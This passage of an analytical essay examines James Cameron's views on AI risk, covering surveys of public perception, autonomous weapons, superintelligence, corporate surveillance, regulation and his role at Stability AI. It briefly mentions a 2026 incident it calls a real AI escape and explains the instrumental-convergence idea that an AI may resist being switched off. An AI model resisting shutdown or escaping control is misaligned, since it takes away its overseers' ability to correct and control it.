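Extinction warnings may also fail for reasons unrelated to films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They find that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. They say extinction warnings fall short because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. If they are right, Piper had reason to worry that the message was failing but may have been wrong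 about the cause.

### News coverage, public figures and surveys

A famous speaker might influence public views of AI risk more than a famous film does. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, an idea that became popular there after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute this to experts taking public positions, since no AI disaster had occurred. *The Terminator* was thirty years old by then, so the film alone can't explain the timing. The study is consistent with Cameron passing on the experts' alarm, but it doesn't show that he adds to it, because he is not an expert in the field and the data end five years before his CTV interview.

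Newspaper coverage of AI was less negative in this period than the complaints about Terminator stills suggest. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid people to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI from *The New York Times* since 1986. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Fear of losing control of AI (the researchers' example was Skynet) more than tripled as a share of AI articles, but the raters found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years. The newspaper linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2*. The fear of losing control grew much later, which counts against the idea that the films caused it.

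News coverage of AI changed in tone after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles published on 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after the release. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In a sample of 400 sentences with such language, the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Most of the increase concerned fraud, abuse and other specific misuse, which critics say the Skynet comparison distracts from. Mentions of vague threats also roughly doubled. Cameron's CTV interview could not have caused these changes, because it took place seven weeks after the study period ended.

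When Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, 40% named films or television shows as a source of information about AI, nearly as many as named social media (45%) or television reports (42%). One Australian wrote that AI could be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". But 52% of respondents expected AI to reduce their privacy, and 53% expected it to destroy jobs. A public that gets some of its ideas about AI from films can evidently still worry about ordinary harms, although the survey can't show what people would have thought without the films.

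Audiences may not all take the same message from the Terminator films. Bode, Huelss and colleagues point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) that the friendly Terminator of the second film protects people, follows their orders and shoots with superhuman precision. A viewer could come away wanting such a machine. Their survey in France, India, Japan and the United States found that people knew little about AI weapons, tended to oppose them and mostly favoured regulation, but the researchers did not try to establish whether films were the cause.

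In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate a range of scenarios, including one that closely echoes the film, "AI considers humans as a threat". Across the scenarios, the public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. Misleading films could produce such a gap, but so could experts' bias in favor of their own field.

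These surveys all predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr report that many people took the break-in as a warning about uncontrolled AI, so the public has a more recent reason to worry than a film from 1984. Piper's complaint may therefore be dated, because people who have read about a real escape may be less likely to laugh at Skynet.

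## Where Cameron's views fall between AI safety and AI ethics

Cameron has explained his views on AI several times since 2023, though newspapers mostly repeat his joke about 1984. He agrees with many AI safety researchers that AI could end humanity. But he sounds more like an AI ethicist when he explains who would be to blame, because he talks about greedy companies and surveillance. He shares arms-control campaigners' fears about weapons, though he doesn't seem to have backed their main demand, a treaty.

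### Weapons

Cameron told CTV News in 2023 that "the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger". He expected something like a nuclear arms race, in which each side builds AI weapons because it is sure the other side will. He also imagined computers fighting a battle too fast for people to step in and de-escalate it.

Cameron's prediction of a race has held up well. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* points to Anduril, an American weapons company that announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2024. Anduril cited an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and warned against ceding ground, the reasoning Cameron had described. But the partnership was for defence against drones, which is far from a war run by computers.

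Cameron said more about weapons in his video message to the Special Competitive Studies Project's summit in October 2024. Poole (2024) paraphrases the whole talk in a personal blog post, *The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out*. Cameron began with the drones in Ukraine, where a soldier still decides whether to fire, and asked what would happen once an AI had "kill authority". He said that a soldier who kills can point to orders, and each officer in the chain of command shares the responsibility, but that it is unclear who answers for it if an AI kills the wrong person. He also said that countries with fewer scruples would adopt such weapons first and put pressure on the rest to follow. According to a caption that the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) wrote for a clip of him, he thinks that if an adversary connected artificial general intelligence to a weapon, others would do the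 same in about ten minutes.

By 2025 Cameron was talking about nuclear weapons. He said in *Rolling Stone* remarks reprinted by GamesRadar+ that commanders have so little time to decide that "it would take a superintelligence to be able to process it". He hoped people would keep a human in the loop, but pointed out that human mistakes had already brought the world close to nuclear war, and he didn't suggest a third option.

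The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and keep the others under human control. Cameron shares the campaigners' fears but talks as if nobody can stop the race. He gave his 2024 talk at a summit on American leadership in robotics, where listeners could easily have taken it as a reason to build faster.

Some AI researchers are nearly as pessimistic as Cameron about a ban on killer robots. In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues write that it would be best if nobody ever developed killer robots, but that "there's too many of them already". Unlike Cameron, they also say what can still be done. They want clear boundaries between civilian and military research, and researchers who advise policymakers and tell the public about military AI "short of AGI". Cameron discusses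 today's drones, but he tends to move on quickly to AGI or superintelligence.

### Superintelligence

Cameron agrees most clearly with AI safety researchers about the risk of extinction. On CTV he sided with the scientists who had just warned of it, and in 2025 he listed superintelligence as one of three "existential threats", along with nuclear weapons and human damage to the climate and the natural world. The 2023 extinction statement has a similar list, with pandemics instead of environmental damage.

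He then added, "Maybe the superintelligence is the answer," but said he wasn't predicting it. Many people who fear superintelligence likewise think that one under human control could do a great deal of good. But Cameron didn't say what would determine which of the two outcomes occurs.

Two months later he was less hopeful. He told Ferguson and Freri that society wasn't doing enough to "put the brakes on" superintelligence, and he blamed "a bunch of rich people trying to get richer". This goes further than the extinction statement, which doesn't call for a slowdown. It is closer to the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

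Cameron doesn't appear to have signed either document, or any other open letter on AI. Hot FM, an Australian radio station, could give readers a different impression because it urged them to sign letters calling for limits on autonomous weapons and then wrote that "the message from Cameron is clear", but the advice about letters came from the station.

### Companies and surveillance

Skynet belongs to the military, but Cameron told the 2024 summit that real AGI would come from business, not "a government-funded program." He worried about private corporations having it, according to Lauren Edmonds, who covered the talk for *Business Insider*. In remarks quoted in Donald Kendal's opinion piece for Blaze Media, Cameron described life with a superintelligence "that follows the goals of a corporation" and knows what everyone has said and where they are. "Surveillance capitalism can toggle pretty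 quickly into digital totalitarianism," he said. Surveillance capitalism, a term the scholar Shoshana Zuboff made popular, means making money by collecting personal data and using it to predict and influence what people do. Cameron called all this scarier than *The Terminator*, if only because it was no longer fiction.

Many people in AI ethics would agree with Cameron about corporate power but might object that he focuses on harms too far in the future. In May 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complaining that Hinton was "skipping over" harms such as nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Cameron blames the same companies as Mitchell does, but mainly for what a superintelligence might let them do later. He has said little about discrimination, one of the main subjects of AI ethics.

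On the AI safety side, a commenter under skluug's EA Forum post looked up what the film's writers thought about the risk of extinction from AI and called Cameron's views "pretty disappointing". Skluug had defended the film, but the commenter was judging Cameron himself. The commenter had found Cameron worrying about lost privacy and about deepfakes, which Cameron said a real Skynet would use to bring humanity down. The criticism seems harsh, because humanity would still be defeated if an AI did it through deception. The commenter preferred Gale Anne Hurd, Cameron's co-writer, who wanted engineers to swear something like the Hippocratic Oath because nobody teaches them to think about "unintended consequences". After the CTV interview, the commenter added Cameron's warning about an arms race.

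### How an AI would go wrong

Hurd's phrase points to a gap in Cameron's account of how an AI might become dangerous. He came closest to explaining this on CTV, when he said that a company developing AI for profit is "teaching greed" and one developing it for defence is "teaching paranoia". He said much the same at the summit where, according to Poole, he predicted that AGI would be as good or as evil as people.

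In Cameron's view, an AI takes after the people who make it. AI safety researchers worry about that too, but they also think that decent people with a harmless purpose could build a dangerous AI. Training may not give a system the goals its makers intended. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, even an AI that runs a railway and was never taught greed or paranoia may resist being switched off, because it couldn't run the railway if it were off.

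Cameron's remedy was to "embed goals and guardrails aligned with the betterment of humanity". He immediately asked "whose morality?", offering Christian, Islamic, Buddhist, Democrat and Republican as candidates. Kendal, who works at the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, answered that AI should protect constitutional rights such as free expression and privacy. That would settle the question for Americans at best. Engineers would also still have to make a very capable system keep to whichever morality people chose, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Cameron may have had this problem in mind too. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's paraphrase, the idea that "we'll teach it to be good like a child" looks fragile once an AI smarter than people controls weapons.

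Accounts of the talk differ on how Cameron treated Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a set of fictional rules that begins by forbidding robots to harm humans. Kendal writes that he offered them as a starting point, while Poole writes that he dismissed them because societies break such rules every day in the name of justice, war or security. He may have done both. In any case, an AI authorized to kill would break the first law by design.

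### Who should make the rules

Cameron is easy to misquote on regulation because he has said different things about two kinds of AI. He told Ferguson and Freri that generative AI needed "massive guardrails", that Hollywood should put them up "internally", and that government regulation would be "too much of a blunt instrument". On *The Town*, a podcast about the film business, he said that governments were "going to mess it up" and that the directors' and actors' guilds should play a big role, as they had in the 2023 strikes. He cared more about the standards artists set for themselves than about what the law allows, because he thinks the overall risk of AI is that "we lose purpose as people".

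In the same podcast, Cameron complained that people who don't work in AI confuse "two massively different flavors" of it. One was superintelligence, which he said he couldn't support without guardrails, because "it will be Skynet".

Den of Geek reported all of this, including the complaint about confusion, under the headline "Only Self-Policing Will Prevent AI From Becoming Skynet". The headline combined Cameron's comments on self-policing, which were about generative AI, with his concerns about superintelligence. Read literally, it implies that he trusts AI companies to restrain themselves, although he had told the ABC that the people in charge were racing each other to get richer.

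Cameron is partly responsible for the confusion, because he uses the word "guardrails" for both kinds of AI and doesn't say who should build them for superintelligence. At the summit he asked for "hard and fast rules" but apparently didn't name anyone to write or enforce them. A guild can keep a synthetic actor out of a film, but it has no power over a company training a superintelligence. Governments do, and they would also have to negotiate any limits on weapons. If Cameron means what he says about putting the brakes on, he probably needs government regulation after all.

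### The seat at Stability AI

Stability AI (2024) announced on 24 September that Cameron had joined its board, a month before he warned the summit about AI companies. The firm is best known for Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Tangermann asked "What could possibly go wrong?" in *James Cameron, Who Warned of Skynet, Joins Board of AI Company*.

Two days later Pernalete (2024) made the case at more length in *How James Cameron Went From Warning Us About AI to Joining Skynet*, for the entertainment site Fortress of Solitude. Pernalete accepted that Cameron's hopes for the technology were genuine, but argued that he was joining an arms race whose ultimate goal was a superintelligence like Skynet. The following year Fox News's *'Terminator' director James Cameron flip-flops on AI* accused Cameron of changing his mind. In June 2026 Roberts (2026) used a scene from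 Cameron's own *Terminator 2* against him in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, for SlashFilm. In the scene, Sarah Connor berates Miles Dyson, the engineer whose microprocessor leads to Skynet. Roberts wants every head of an AI company to watch it on repeat, and the article's summary adds that Cameron should pay attention too.

Pernalete's argument is the weakest of these, because Stability AI isn't trying to build a superintelligence. Siegler writes in *Terminator Creator Joins an AI Board* that "Stability is not Skynet". Dina (2026) reports in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* that the company now says it makes AI products for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment.

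Cameron makes a similar distinction. Edmonds quotes him as "bullish" on AI but "not so keen" on AGI. He had already treated the two differently in 2023, when he took the risk of extinction seriously but dismissed AI screenwriters. The charge of flip-flopping is therefore overstated, though the distinction could look convenient because he drew it a month after joining the board.

His reasons for joining were mostly practical. He said in 2024 that he had been at the forefront of computer-generated imagery for three decades and that generative AI would give artists new ways to tell stories. On a podcast the next year, quoted by Fox News, he said he wanted to learn what developers were aiming for and what it took to build a model for a particular job, so that he could fit AI into visual effects work. According to BGR, he also told Reuters in December 2025 that he had to find savings before making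 two more *Avatar* films, and that he saw value in AI as long as it didn't replace actors.

Cameron's critics would have a stronger case if they didn't bring up Skynet. In November 2025, Cameron told CBS that it was "horrifying" that generative AI could make up an actor and a whole performance from a text prompt. Stability AI sells software that makes images and video from text prompts. Cameron can answer that an effects shot isn't an invented actor, and he does seem to draw the line at performers. That distinction is less reassuring for other film workers. He told the ABC that he was "so not interested" in finished shots made without artists, but if AI makes effects cheaper, that will probably be partly because studios pay effects artists for fewer hours.

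He also has money invested in AI. In August 2026, when the three largest record companies bought stakes in Stability AI, Dina named him among its individual shareholders. Neither Cameron nor the company appears to have announced that he has left its board, though his shareholding does not itself show that he is still a director. A month later his company Lightstorm Vision bought Outsyders, whose AI-driven tools for 3D film production he had used on a Billie Eilish concert documentary (Chitwood 2026, *James Cameron's Lightstorm Acquires AI-Driven 3D Tech Company Outsyders*).

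These interests are unlikely to explain his views on weapons or extinction, which he held before he joined the board. He also risks little by attacking the companies racing to build AGI, since Stability AI isn't one of them. But he stands to gain if people agree with his opposition to government regulation of generative AI. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images are suing Stability AI for copying their work to train its models, and a strict law on training data could hurt the company badly, whereas rules that Hollywood makes for itself would mainly bind studios. Cameron may still sincerely believe that the guilds would do a better job than legislators. Neither Den of Geek nor Ferguson and Freri mentioned Stability AI when they quoted him on the subject.
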